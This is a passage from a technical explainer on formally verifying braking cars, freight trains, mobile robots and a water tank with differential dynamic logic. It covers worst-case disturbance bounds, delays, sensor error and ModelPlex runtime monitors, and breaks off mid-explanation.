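The controller commands acceleration a, but the car's actual acceleration may vary anywhere between a − l and a + u. The differential equation has no single solution, because the car's motion depends on the whole history of the disturbance. Platzer and Quesel therefore use a differential invariant, a condition they prove by comparing rates of change instead of solving the equation.

The new loop invariant replaces B by B − u, the braking that remains when the disturbance is at its worst:

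```
v² ≤ 2(B − u)(m − x),   with B > u
```

While the car brakes, v' is at most −(B − u), so v² falls at a rate of at least 2(B − u)v. The right-hand side falls at exactly that rate. So if the inequality holds when braking begins, it continues to hold however the disturbance varies within its bounds.

For the decision to accelerate, the worst case is a disturbance that pushes the car forwards in both phases. A becomes A + u and B becomes B − u, which changes the controller's test to

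```
2(B − u)(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)((A + u)T² + 2Tv)
```

The original proof could calculate where the car would be after t seconds. Here Platzer and Quesel use the test as the differential invariant, with the remaining time T − t in place of T. At t = 0 this invariant is the test the car has just passed. As t increases, the allowance for further acceleration shrinks, and comparing rates of change shows that the room left never shrinks faster than the room required. At t = T the allowance is zero, and the differential invariant reduces to the loop invariant.

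The bound l does not appear in the test because unexpected extra braking only stops the car sooner. Engineers can therefore set l generously without reducing performance. Increasing the bound u, however, increases the room the car needs. For the baseline car, u = 0.5 m/s² is enough for the 5% slope and raises the required room from 42.814 m to 47.575 m. With u = 1 m/s², the required room is 53.526 m. This is half a metre more than for the car with 4 m/s² brakes, because the disturbance may also add to the car's acceleration. Platzer and Quesel prove that the required distance is necessary as well as sufficient for preserving the invariant, so a cleverer proof could not reduce it.

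Adding the disturbance also made the proof less automatic. The main safety proof went from 250 seconds with no human help to 390 seconds with five user interventions.

Some effects are too large to cover as a disturbance. Brakes that build up from zero provide no braking at first, so u would have to be at least B, which violates the condition B > u. The modeller has to treat the build-up as an additional delay or describe it in the equations.

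When both systems are models, it is possible to prove that one over-approximates the other. Many trains regulate their speed with a proportional-integral controller, which chooses the acceleration from the current speed error and the sum of past errors. Platzer and Quesel prove a formula of the form [detailed model]⟨simple model⟩(same position and same time). This means that wherever such a controller takes the train, a simpler model that can choose any acceleration between −B and A can reach the same position at the same time. This was the most laborious proof in the study, with 19 interventions. The formula compares position and time but not speed, and Platzer and Quesel prove the safety of the detailed controller separately.

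### Freight trains with realistic brakes

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has a motion model for freight trains in which several forces compete:

```
mass · acceleration = engine − brakes − slope − curve − resistance
```

Brake force starts low, builds up steadily as air pressure changes along the train, and levels off at a maximum. Resistance is the sum of a constant, a term proportional to speed and a term proportional to speed squared. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) verified train controllers against all of these forces. Earlier dL proofs about trains each left out at least two of slope, curvature, resistance and brake build-up. Kabra and colleagues consider those results inapplicable to most real situations, and warn that neglecting slope or brake build-up can make an otherwise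 verified controller unsafe.

Even without air brakes, the exact solution of the richer equations involves the tangent function, and no general procedure decides arithmetic of that kind. Kabra and colleagues therefore keep every force in the plant and have the controller estimate its stopping distance with a simpler formula. KeYmaera X then checks that the controller's decisions are safe under the full equations. The two-line car model simplifies the plant instead, and no prover can check that simplification.

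The first of their formulas looks familiar. Let s be the forward acceleration on the steepest downhill slope that the railway permits. In the letters of the braking car, the train may continue driving freely only if the distance to its limit is greater than

```
vT + (A + s)T²/2 + (v + (A + s)T)² / (2(B − s))
```

This is the distance for a car with a disturbance of u = s. B is the braking available immediately, and the formula ignores the air brakes. The resulting distance is safe but longer than necessary, so Kabra and colleagues tighten the formula in stages.

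Kabra and colleagues start with the slope. Track gradients change gradually, so the current gradient limits how bad the gradient can get before the train's next control decision. Calculating that worst gradient is circular, because it depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the gradient. They first calculate a crude upper limit on speed from the steepest permitted slope, then use it to get a better limit on the gradient. Repeating the step would tighten the result further, but by less each time.

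The next formula accounts for the train's air brakes. Its proof needs three cases because the brake pressure may already be at its maximum, may reach it before the train stops, or may still be rising when the train stops.

Finally, to handle resistance, the controller replaces the exact equation with a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function using its current value and rates of change. The approximation is a safe overestimate only while the train has enough power to accelerate, so the controller checks this condition and otherwise uses a coarser formula. To justify the polynomial, the proof introduces an imaginary "ghost" train that always meets the worst slope and curve allowed by the earlier bounds. The real train can never go faster than the ghost, so any distance long enough for the ghost is also long enough for the real train.

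A train's movement authority is the stretch of track that the signalling system lets it use. The final theorem guarantees that a train never reaches the end of that stretch if it starts farther from the end than its braking distance, however many control cycles follow. The proof represents the track as an unspecified function from position to slope, with limits on how steep the slope is and how quickly it changes. A railway can use its own map and train data without a new proof, provided the data stay within those limits.

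One precondition excludes some real trains because it requires the immediately available braking to be stronger than the pull of the steepest slope. An underpowered train standing on a 3% downhill slope does not meet this condition, and in simulation it starts rolling before its air brakes build up enough force to hold it.

Kabra and colleagues compared their controller in simulation with a braking algorithm from the FRA's reports. That algorithm should stop a train no more than 1,000 feet (305 m) before its limit.

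| Simulated track | FRA algorithm | Same algorithm without its safety margin | Verified controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough with 0.5% slopes | 616 m short (2,021 ft) | 2.7 m too far (9 ft) | 101 m short (332 ft) |
| Crest with 3% slopes | 469 m short (1,539 ft) | 4.3 m too far (14 ft) | 161 m short (528 ft) |

The theorem applies only to the first row. The train on the crest is underpowered and violates the precondition, so only the simulation shows that it stops successfully. Both rows come from a simulator that uses the same equations as the proof, so the distances measure how tight the controller's formulas are relative to the FRA model. A real train could still brake differently from the model.

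### What wide bounds cost

An obvious objection to all this is that a controller designed for the worst case will be too timid to use. For some bounds that is correct. The room that the baseline car needs at 20 m/s rises steeply as the disturbance approaches the strength of the brakes:

| Disturbance u (m/s²) | Room needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8 m |
| 1 | 53.5 m |
| 2 | 71.4 m |
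| 3 | 107.1 m |
| 4 | 214.2 m |

At u = 5 the brakes may have no effect, so no distance is enough. A modeller who picks a large u as a precaution can easily end up with a car that never accelerates in traffic.

The train study shows that a proof can also make a controller less conservative. The FRA algorithm predicts the stopping distance by stepping through the equations numerically, which introduces errors that are hard to predict. In the trough, its estimate was too short for 19 of the 400 end points that Kabra and colleagues tried. The algorithm compensates by adding a fixed margin and one that depends on speed, so the train in the table began braking 536 m earlier than under the verified controller. Without the margins, the train passed its limit at 2.4 m/s. The verified controller needs no margin for calculation errors because the proof covers the error in its formulas. The train left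 101 m of track unused under this controller, about 15% of its braking distance.

Kabra's account for general readers, *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), reports a fourfold improvement in some scenarios and no overshoot in any scenario checked. These figures probably make the verified controller look slightly better than it would on a working railway, where the safety margin also has to cover errors in the brake data. The simulation has no such errors. A railway unsure of its brakes would have to enter a lower value for B, which would use up part of the gain.

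So how much a bound restricts the machine depends mostly on how much engineers know about the physical conditions. A bound that uses the gradient under the train restricts it much less than one that assumes the steepest hill on the network. Engineers can also choose a moderate bound and have a prediction monitor check decisions against it while the machine runs.

### What "robust" means in recent dL results

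Choosing u takes measurements, so it would be convenient if the logic could guarantee some tolerance by itself. Two papers from 2026 prove results about "robust" systems in dL, but they claim less than the word may suggest.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer define robust dL by requiring strict inequalities, such as x < m, in conclusions and non-strict ones, such as v ≥ 0, in assumptions. A formula like −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0, is therefore not allowed as a conclusion. For the part of robust dL that they study, the rule ensures that a formula true in one state is also true in all sufficiently close states. With this restriction, every valid formula in this part with no free variables has a proof that a computer can find.

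This part of the logic mainly covers reachability, which diamond formulas express. It includes box formulas only if they contain no loops and their motion is bounded. The braking car's safety theorem is a box formula around a loop, so the result does not apply to it. Abou El Wafa and Platzer leave safety to future work.

A single braking manoeuvre does fit, and it shows what "sufficiently close" can mean. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s² and must stop with x < m. With 41 m of room, it still stops in time if the brakes deliver only 4.88 m/s². With 40.001 m of room, it has 1 mm to spare, and brakes of 4.9998 m/s² are already too weak. The claim is robust in both cases, but robustness guarantees only that some tolerance exists, and the second car's tolerance is far too small to be useful on a road.

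*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* addresses safety for a single continuous motion that follows polynomial differential equations for a limited time. A system is robustly safe if it starts inside the safe set, possibly on its edge, and is strictly inside at every later moment. Allowing a start on the edge matters for loop invariants, because each cycle may begin where the invariant only just holds. If the starting and safe sets are bounded, every robustly safe problem of this kind has a dL proof that an algorithm can find.

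The baseline car does not qualify, because if it brakes at 20 m/s with exactly 40 m of room, v² and 2B(m − x) remain equal all the way to the obstacle. The car therefore stays on the boundary of the invariant, and braking even slightly weaker than modelled violates it. Computing the invariant with 4.9 m/s² for brakes that deliver 5 m/s² removes this problem while the car is moving, but the engineer has to choose the lower value.

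Even a robustly safe system may be unable to tolerate a constant disturbance, however small. The paper's example is a point that starts at position 0 with speed 0, accelerates at 1, and must not go below 0. It is robustly safe because its position is positive at every later moment. But any constant backward drift, however weak, takes it below 0 before it recovers. It can tolerate a disturbance that starts at zero and grows slowly with time.

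The paper also gives an algorithm that takes a tolerance δ, a required distance (possibly varying over time) from the unsafe states. The algorithm answers "robustly safe" or "not δ-safe", and may give either answer if both are true. If an engineer asks about a 10 cm clearance and the answer is "robustly safe", some clearance exists, but it may be less than 10 cm. The tolerance δ measures how far the undisturbed model stays from danger, and converting that distance into an allowance for weak brakes takes a separate calculation.

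## Allowing for delays, sampling and sensor error

A wider plant model can cover weak brakes and hilly roads, but it still assumes a perfect computer. In the two-line program, the controller reads the true position and speed and decides instantly, and the brakes respond at once. The program's only allowance for real hardware is the bound T on the time between decisions, and some models omit even that.

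### Event-triggered and time-triggered control

An event-triggered controller acts at the exact instant when something happens. For the braking car, the natural event is the moment when the room left shrinks to the stopping distance:

```
ctrl  ≡ if v² ≥ 2B(m − x) then a := −B else a := A
plant ≡ {x' = v, v' = a & v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2B(m − x)}
      ∪ {x' = v, v' = a & v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≥ 2B(m − x)}
```

This car can be proved safe using the loop invariant v² ≤ 2B(m − x). It may accelerate while v² is less than 2B(m − x), and must stop accelerating when the two sides become equal. The controller then brakes, which keeps the two sides equal until the car stops. The theorem no longer contains the bound T, and at 20 m/s the car may accelerate with any distance above 40 m, whereas the original program requires 42.814 m.

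The theorem isn't vacuous, because the second motion lets the car continue past the braking point. The problem is the first domain constraint, which stops the modeled motion at the braking point until the controller has run. Platzer (2013) explains in *Events & Delays* that a faithful implementation would have to monitor the state continuously, while real control software runs only at intervals.

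Suppose the software runs every 0.1 s and the car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s. At one check the car is 40.001 m from the obstacle, so the controller does not brake. At the next check it is 38.001 m away, 2 m past its braking point, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. If it was accelerating between the two checks, it hits at 5.3 m/s.

Published algorithms contain the same gap. The dynamic window algorithm, which Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun introduced in 1997 for steering mobile robots, allows any speed from which the robot can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle on its path, which is the same as the 40 m condition. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) points out that the algorithm neglects the robot's reaction time, and adds the missing margin in its proofs.

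A time-triggered controller, like the one in the original two-line program, runs at least once every T seconds and must choose an action that will still be safe when it next runs. Platzer recommends verifying an event-triggered design first and then refining it into a time-triggered one, because any difficulty with the refinement may indicate a problem in the event-triggered design.

Refining a controller to allow for delays can take several attempts. In Platzer's ping-pong example, the ball must stay at or below height 5, but if the controller runs only once a second, the ball can be at height 3 at one check and 6 at the next. A second version therefore predicts the height one second ahead and uses the paddle if the prediction exceeds 5, but the ball can still go above 5 between checks. With gravity set to 1, a ball at height 4.7 rising at speed 0.8 reaches 5.02 before falling to exactly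 5 at the next check. Platzer needs three more versions to get a controller that is provably safe and doesn't hit the ball while it is still near the ground.

The braking car avoids this complication, because a test that allows for the full cycle also covers every earlier moment.

### Jitter and missed cycles

Mitsch and Platzer note that the time between decisions may vary from cycle to cycle, because t ≤ T only sets a maximum. The theorem therefore covers jitter, the small irregularities in when a program runs, as long as no gap between decisions exceeds T.

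T must be the longest possible time between controller runs, not the average. Suppose the car's computer nearly always runs the controller every 0.1 s, but skips one run when it is busy. A car that has just passed the test with 42.814 m of room then accelerates for 0.2 s, reaches 20.4 m/s and hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s. The correct value is T = 0.2 s, which raises the required room to 45.656 m.

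Current work still models time this way. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025), which combines dL proofs about physics with proofs about Java programs, uses a plant with the same clock and the same limit t ≤ T. The value of T has to come from an analysis of the software and the processor, and a dL proof takes it as given.

### Delays between reading and braking

In a real car, reading a sensor, evaluating the test and applying the brakes all take time.

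The simplest remedy is to make T larger. Mitsch and colleagues use one bound to cover sensor delay, actuator delay, computation and the sampling period. T must cover the time from the last reading that allowed the car to accelerate until the brakes act.

Suppose the brakes respond 0.2 s after the controller's decision, and the engine keeps pulling in the meantime. The baseline car passes its test with 42.814 m of room and accelerates for 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s. In that time it covers 6.09 m and reaches 20.6 m/s, which leaves 36.724 m:

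```
v² = 20.6² − 2 · 5 · 36.724 ≈ 57.1
```

The car hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s, or 27 km/h. With T = 0.3 s in the test, the controller requires 48.526 m and the car stops in time.

The larger T gives the right distance, but some histories of the delayed car are still not runs of the two-line program. A delayed car can start to accelerate on the strength of a reading that is 0.2 s old, at a moment when a fresh reading would fail the test. The two-line program never does that. To bring such cases into the proof, the modeller can store the command in a variable c and let the old command stay in force for up to L seconds:

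```
ctrl  ≡ (?2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(A(T + L)² + 2(T + L)v); c := A) ∪ c := −B
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ L};
        a := c; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
```

The first motion may end at any time up to L, so the delay can vary from cycle to cycle. The loop invariant must now account for the command in force. If the car is braking, it needs only its stopping distance. If it is accelerating, it needs enough room to accelerate for another L seconds and then stop. The precondition must also specify which command is in force at the start.

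This version is a sound description of the car only if the delay L is at most the cycle time T. With a longer delay, the clock can already be past T when the second motion should begin. The domain constraint is then false, and the model silently discards the run. In the example above, the delay is 0.2 s and the cycle is 0.1 s, so two commands are always in transit and the model needs a variable for each.

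Many published models have no such variable. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, for instance, implicitly assumes that the control command stays constant during each stretch of motion, which excludes a new command taking effect partway through.

Stored commands work because a digital controller issues a finite number of them in any period. An analogue system might instead adjust the brakes continuously according to the distance 0.2 s earlier. Its equation would be v'(t) = f(x(t − 0.2)), and the car's future would depend on its whole path over the past 0.2 s. Platzer defines the differential equations of dL in the form x' = f(x), so the rate of change depends only on the present state. A modeller can approximate the delayed equation with a few extra variables, but then has to bound the approximation error separately.

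The proof also cannot cover a delay with no upper limit. If a braking command can get lost in the car's network and nothing resends it, no value of L is correct.

### Errors in the sensor readings

Sensor error enters a model as a second copy of a variable. The plant moves the car according to its true speed v, while the controller sees only a measured speed v̂:

```
v̂ := *; ?(v − Δv ≤ v̂ ≤ v + Δv)
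```

The proof then covers every pattern of error within the bound Δv, including one where the error is always in the most dangerous direction. The test amounts to assuming that the speedometer meets its specification.

Suppose the baseline car's speedometer shows 20 m/s when the true speed is 20.5 m/s. The test passes when the obstacle is 42.814 m away. The car accelerates for the next 0.1 s, covering 2.06 m and reaching 20.7 m/s, then brakes but hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. The safe test uses the highest speed consistent with the reading, v̂ + Δv. With Δv = 0.5 m/s, it requires 44.909 m.

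A position error is simpler to allow for. If the car may be 0.5 m closer to the obstacle than its sensors indicate, the controller adds 0.5 m to the required distance. Without that addition, the car reaches the obstacle at 2.2 m/s.

### Verified robots with inexact sensors and actuators

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016, preprint) proved theorems of this kind for robots that drive along curves in two dimensions, among obstacles that may move in any direction at speeds up to V. The theorems guarantee that a moving robot never touches an obstacle, which the article calls passive safety. An obstacle may still run into a robot that has stopped.

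In the letters of the braking car, a robot with perfect sensors may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

```
v²/2B + V·v/B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V))
```

For V = 0 this is the braking car's test, divided by 2B. The other terms cover the distance an obstacle can travel towards the robot before the robot has stopped. Three further models each add one kind of error:

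| Error | How the model represents it | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The measured position is within Δp of the true one | Add Δp |
| Actuators | In each cycle, an unknown factor between Δa and 1 scales the commanded acceleration or braking | Replace B by B·Δa and leave A as it is |
| Speed | The measured speed is within Δv of the true one and never negative | Replace v by v̂ + Δv |

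The actuator test assumes bad luck in both directions. The robot accelerates on good ground with full force, and then has to brake on a slippery patch. For the braking car with Δa = 0.8, the formula gives 53.015 m, the same distance as for brakes of 4 m/s². (A summary table in the preprint squares one of the factors in this test. The verified model does not, and the squared version only makes the distance longer.)

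Mitsch and colleagues proved all three theorems in KeYmaera. They had to supply the invariants for the loops and differential equations, and they simplified some of the arithmetic by hand. KeYmaera ran 85% of the steps automatically across all the proofs in the article. Adding bounded error to a model therefore mostly requires finding the right test, and the proof is then much the same as before.

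The models still make some generous assumptions:

- The actuator factor can change in every cycle but stays constant within one. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use a similar pattern, in which the actual command is anywhere within a fixed distance of the intended one and keeps its value until the next cycle.
- The robot with an inexact speedometer still knows exactly when it has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to tell. This is plausible for wheels with rotation sensors, but the theorem depends on it.
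- Each theorem covers one kind of error. None of the three covers a robot with an uncertain position, an uncertain speed and weak actuators all at once.

In the article's basic model, obstacles change direction only when the robot's controller makes a decision. Another model removes this sampling assumption by putting the obstacle's decisions in an inner loop, so an obstacle can change direction any number of times between the controller's decisions. The same distance test remains safe because it doesn't assume that the obstacle keeps its course.

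The preprint evaluates the formulas for sample designs and reports no trials with a physical robot. One sample robot has A = B = 1 m/s² and T = 0.05 s, and passes through a doorway with 25 cm of clearance. With perfect sensors and stationary obstacles, it may drive at 0.61 m/s. A position error of 10 cm lowers that to 0.45 m/s, and with an error of 25 cm the robot is not allowed to accelerate. These results show how much faster a robot may drive with a better sensor, but they are not evidence that a particular robot's position error stays below 10 cm.

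### Combining the margins

A real car has all of these faults together. Let T stand for the whole time from reading to braking, B for the weakest braking and Δx for the position error. The braking car may then accelerate only if its measured distance to the obstacle is at least

```
Δx + (v̂ + Δv)T + AT²/2 + (v̂ + Δv + AT)²/2B
```

With a speedometer reading of 20 m/s, the requirement grows as follows. Each row keeps the allowances from the rows above it.

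| Allowance added | Room needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 m |
| The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 48.5 m |
| The true speed is up to 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 50.8 m |
| The obstacle is up to 0.5 m closer than measured | 51.3 m |
| The brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 62.4 m |

A car with all four faults and the original test would hit the obstacle at about 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.

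The safe procedure is to put every error into one model and prove that model safe, because the errors reinforce each other. A late response lets the car gain speed, and weak brakes then need more distance to remove each extra metre per second. Working out each margin separately and adding them up gives 61.3 m, which is about a metre too little, and a car that relies on it can still hit the obstacle at 2.9 m/s. Proving the four corrections in four separate theorems would not reveal this shortfall.

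The table also helps engineers decide where to spend money. The 0.2 s delay by itself adds 5.7 m to the room the car needs, over twice as much as both sensor errors together. For this car, a faster brake actuator would save more room than perfect sensors.

The 62.4 m figure assumes that every error takes its worst value at the same moment, which will be rare. The theorem doesn't account for this rarity because dL assigns no probabilities to the values within a bound.

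### What a fixed bound cannot describe

Neither differential dynamic logic nor the robust version by Abou El Wafa and Platzer provides a way to choose L, Δx, Δv and T. Someone has to supply these numbers, and for some faults no usable number exists.

Engineers often model sensor noise with a normal distribution, under which large errors are very unlikely but never impossible. The proof has to cover every possible reading, so Mitsch and colleagues can use such a distribution only after cutting it off at a fixed limit. They suggest, for example, an interval of two standard deviations, and say that the safety guarantee then becomes a safety probability.

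That probability applies to a single reading. If a position sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the 0.5 m bound is two standard deviations, and about 2.3% of readings will be wrong by more than that in the dangerous direction. At ten readings a second, this happens about once every four seconds. Most of these errors are harmless, because the car is rarely at the limit of its test, but the theorem doesn't cover any drive in which one occurs. A bound of five standard deviations, 1.25 m, reduces the chance of a violation to about 1% per hour of driving. This figure assumes that the normal distribution is still accurate so far from its centre, and confirming that takes millions of readings.

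**Dropped and stale readings.** At 20 m/s, a position reading that was exact when the sensor took it is wrong by 0.5 m after 0.025 s. If readings have a known maximum age, the modeller can count that age as part of the delay. But if a sensor freezes and keeps repeating its last value, its readings have no maximum age. The preprint by Mitsch and colleagues lists an extra safety distance for intermittent sensor failure, but gives no model or theorem for it.

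**Objects that the perception software misses.** Suppose a camera system overlooks a stationary car 43 m ahead and reports the next one, at 150 m. Formally, this is a position error of 107 m. If the error bound were wide enough to include it, a car travelling at 20 m/s could not accelerate with less than about 150 m of clear road, and the next missed object could cause an even larger error. One of the robot theorems handles a limited field of view by requiring the robot to be able to stop within the area it can see. The theorem gives no guarantee about obstacles that the robot did not see when it chose its path.

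Correlated sensor errors don't affect the guarantee as long as each error stays within its bound, because the worst case already includes every combination. Correlation matters when a design relies on a backup sensor. If each of two sensors exceeds its bound on one drive in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one drive in a million. If fog causes both failures, both could fail together on one drive in a thousand. The dL formula is the same in either case, so a safety argument that depends on the second sensor has to justify independence by other means.

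For errors with known probabilities, Mitsch and colleagues refer to stochastic dL, an extension Platzer introduced in 2011. Its programs can make random choices and contain stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts on the motion continuously. A proof can then put an upper limit on the probability that a quantity, such as the car's position, ever exceeds a given value. This suits noise with unbounded tails much better than a fixed interval does.

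However, stochastic dL requires the modeller to supply whole probability distributions, including the rare large errors and any dependence between faults. These are harder to measure than a maximum, and a theorem based on the wrong distribution can be as misleading as one based on the wrong bound. Nor does it solve the perception problem, unless someone can say how often the software overlooks a car and under what conditions. Platzer's 2019 overview describes KeYmaera X as a prover for ordinary dL and a related logic of games, so a stochastic proof can't simply reuse its automation.

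## Monitoring whether the real system still fits the model

A proof that assumes bounds on delay, brake strength and sensor error applies to a drive only if those bounds hold throughout. Engineers cannot establish this in advance, because tyres wear, valves stick and sensors age. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, published in 2014 and extended in 2016, therefore checks it while the machine runs. ModelPlex turns a verified dL model into arithmetic conditions, called monitors, that a computer evaluates in every control cycle. If a condition fails, a simple verified controller takes over.

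Their running example is a water tank. Here x is the amount of water and m the tank's capacity, both in litres, so the safety condition is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. At least once every T seconds the controller sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains:

```
ctrl  ≡ f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T)
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = f, t' = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
```

The test permits any inflow that cannot overfill the tank within one cycle. If a 10-litre tank holds 9.8 litres and T = 0.5 s, the inflow may be at most 0.4 litres per second.

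### Why checking for safety itself is too late

The simplest monitor would check the safety condition, but it would detect a problem in the tank too late, because the water has already overflowed when x ≤ 10 fails. Such a monitor can work for ordinary software, which can stop and raise an error before any harm is done.

Monitoring the loop invariant is hardly better than monitoring the safety condition. For the tank, the two are the same. For the braking car, the invariant is the stopping-distance condition, and a car that satisfies it at one check can pass its braking point before the next, as in the event-triggered design.

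A machine can also satisfy the loop invariant after its physical behavior stops matching the model. Suppose a car's brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. If it starts braking at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The invariant holds for the first 25 m of braking, so a monitor that checks it ten times a second raises no alarm for 1.5 s. A monitor that checks each change in speed against the model would raise an alarm after 0.1 s, when the car has slowed to 19.6 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5 m/s.

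### From possible runs to arithmetic

ModelPlex checks the transfer condition for one observed change at a time. Write x, f and t for the values at the previous sample and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values now. The change fits the model if at least one run leads from the old values to the new ones, which is a diamond formula:

```
⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

A diamond is enough here, because a single run explains the observation.

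A computer in the tank could not evaluate this formula quickly, since it would have to search through repetitions, flows and durations. KeYmaera X does that work in advance by applying proof rules to the formula:

1. The loop becomes a single pass. This makes the check stricter, but one pass is all that should happen between two samples.
2. The assignment f := * becomes "there is a flow f", and the test becomes a condition on that flow.
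3. The differential equation becomes its solution. There must be a duration s after which the level is x + fs, and the domain constraint must hold at every moment up to s.
4. The equations at the end of the formula settle the unknowns: f must equal f⁺, and s must equal t⁺. The level changes at a constant rate, so it is never negative in between if it is not negative at either end.

Only arithmetic remains:

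```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T
```

The prover cannot prove this formula because its truth depends on measurements. Platzer describes the result as a proof that is mostly done before the machine starts, with monitors filling in the missing steps at runtime. Inserting numbers into the formula takes time proportional to its length. If a program has several options, as the braking car's does, the monitor joins the conditions for each option with "or".

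Such conditions are easy to get wrong by hand. Mitsch and Platzer point out that translating t := 0 as t⁺ = 0 is a tempting mistake, because the clock has moved on by the next sample. They also note that the domain constraint has to hold at the start of the motion as well as at the end. KeYmaera X avoids such mistakes by proving that the arithmetic implies the diamond formula. For models without nested loops whose differential equations have simple solutions, Mitsch and Platzer prove that a computer can always construct the monitor.

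The formula works equally well on recorded data, and engineers can compile it to machine code, which then has to allow for rounding.

### The three monitors

**The model monitor** is the formula just derived. Its theorem says that if the model has a safety proof, the first sample satisfies the precondition, and every pair of consecutive samples since then has passed the monitor, then the latest sample satisfies both the safety condition and the loop invariant. The proof joins the model's runs between consecutive samples into one long run, to which the box formula applies.

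Suppose the controller orders the permitted 0.4 litres per second but the valve delivers 0.5. After half a second the level should be 10 litres, but the reading is 10.05. The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ fails, so the monitor raises an alarm, but the tank has already overflowed.

**The controller monitor** checks a decision before it reaches the valve. It comes from the formula ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ Q), where the domain constraint Q ensures the motion can begin. For the tank, this reduces to −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T and x ≥ 0. If the loop invariant held before the decision and the decision passes, the verified controller could have made the same decision and the invariant still holds.

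The theorem requires no knowledge of the software that made the decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this to a car whose black-box controller sets the velocity directly. The car's monitor is p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0, where p is the car's position. The same arrangement can shield a learned controller. However, the controller monitor relies on the physics following the model, so it accepts the order for 0.4 litres per second despite the faulty valve.

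**The prediction monitor** also checks a decision in advance, but allows for physics that deviates from the model by up to a stated bound δ:

```
⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ Q ∧ [plant with deviation up to δ] J)
```

The inner box formula requires the loop invariant J to hold in every state the deviating plant can reach before the next cycle. The worst case is extra inflow of δ for the full T seconds, so the tank's new condition is x + (f⁺ + δ)T ≤ m. With δ = 0.1 litres per second, the monitor permits an inflow of at most 0.3 litres per second. If the valve then delivers 0.4 litres per second, the tank fills to exactly 10 litres and does not overflow. The theorem applies only if J held before the decision, the deviation stays within δ, and the next check comes within T seconds.

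The monitors can give different results for the same half-second. Each case in the table starts at 9.8 litres and shows the level that results if the order goes ahead.

| Flow ordered | Flow delivered | Controller monitor | Prediction monitor | Level afterwards | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails | 10.05 | Fails |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Passes | Fails | 10.00 | Passes |
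| 0.4 | 0.5 | Passes | Fails | 10.05 | Fails |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Passes | Passes | 10.00 | Fails |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Passes | Passes | 10.10 | Fails |

In the last row the deviation is 0.3, three times the bound, so the prediction monitor's theorem does not apply.

Mitsch and Platzer suggest proving safety for an ideal plant and accounting for deviations from it only in the monitor. This works for the tank because draining at 1 litre per second outweighs an error of 0.1, but it can fail for other machines because the prediction monitor checks only one cycle ahead. One example is the braking car on the 5% slope, which adds about 0.5 m/s² forwards. At 20 m/s with 43.02 m of room, the monitor lets the car accelerate because it will still satisfy v² ≤ 2B(m − x) after 0.1 s. But that invariant guarantees that the car can stop in time only if it brakes at the full 5 m/s², and the slope reduces its braking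 to about 4.5 m/s². One cycle later the monitor rejects even braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s.

A lasting disturbance therefore belongs in the verified model itself, as in Platzer and Quesel's train model.

### What a passed check proves

Passing every model check so far proves that the samples could have come from a run of the model, and therefore that the machine was safe at every sample, but it proves nothing about the next cycle.

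The check also cannot detect what happens between samples. If the level is 9.8 litres at one sample and 10 litres at the next, after an order for 0.4 litres per second, the check passes even if a surge briefly raised the level to 10.2 litres in between. Ruling this out requires a bound on how much the real flow can differ from the ordered one. If engineers have no such bound, Mitsch and Platzer still regard the monitors as correct tests for deviations at the sampling points, but the response to an alarm is then a best effort with no guarantee.

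The basic model monitor leaves some assumptions unchecked. It covers only the variables that the program changes, and the theorem takes the rest to be constant. A pedestrian at m could therefore walk towards the braking car without causing an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer allow engineers to add conditions such as m⁺ = m, which would catch this if the car measures the pedestrian's position. They also prove that quantities irrelevant to the model, such as the temperature of the water, may change freely.

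A constant like B is harder to check because it affects the measurements only while the car brakes. If the monitor runs ten checks per second, a car that cruises for an hour passes 36,000 checks without any of them testing the brakes.

### Readings with bounded error

The exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is useless with a real sensor, because even slight noise violates it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) instead check whether some pair of true values, each compatible with its sensor reading, fits the model.

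Suppose the level sensor is accurate to within Δ, and write x̂ and x̂⁺ for the old and new readings.

- The old reading places the true level x between x̂ − Δ and x̂ + Δ.
- According to the model, the true level is now x + f⁺t⁺.
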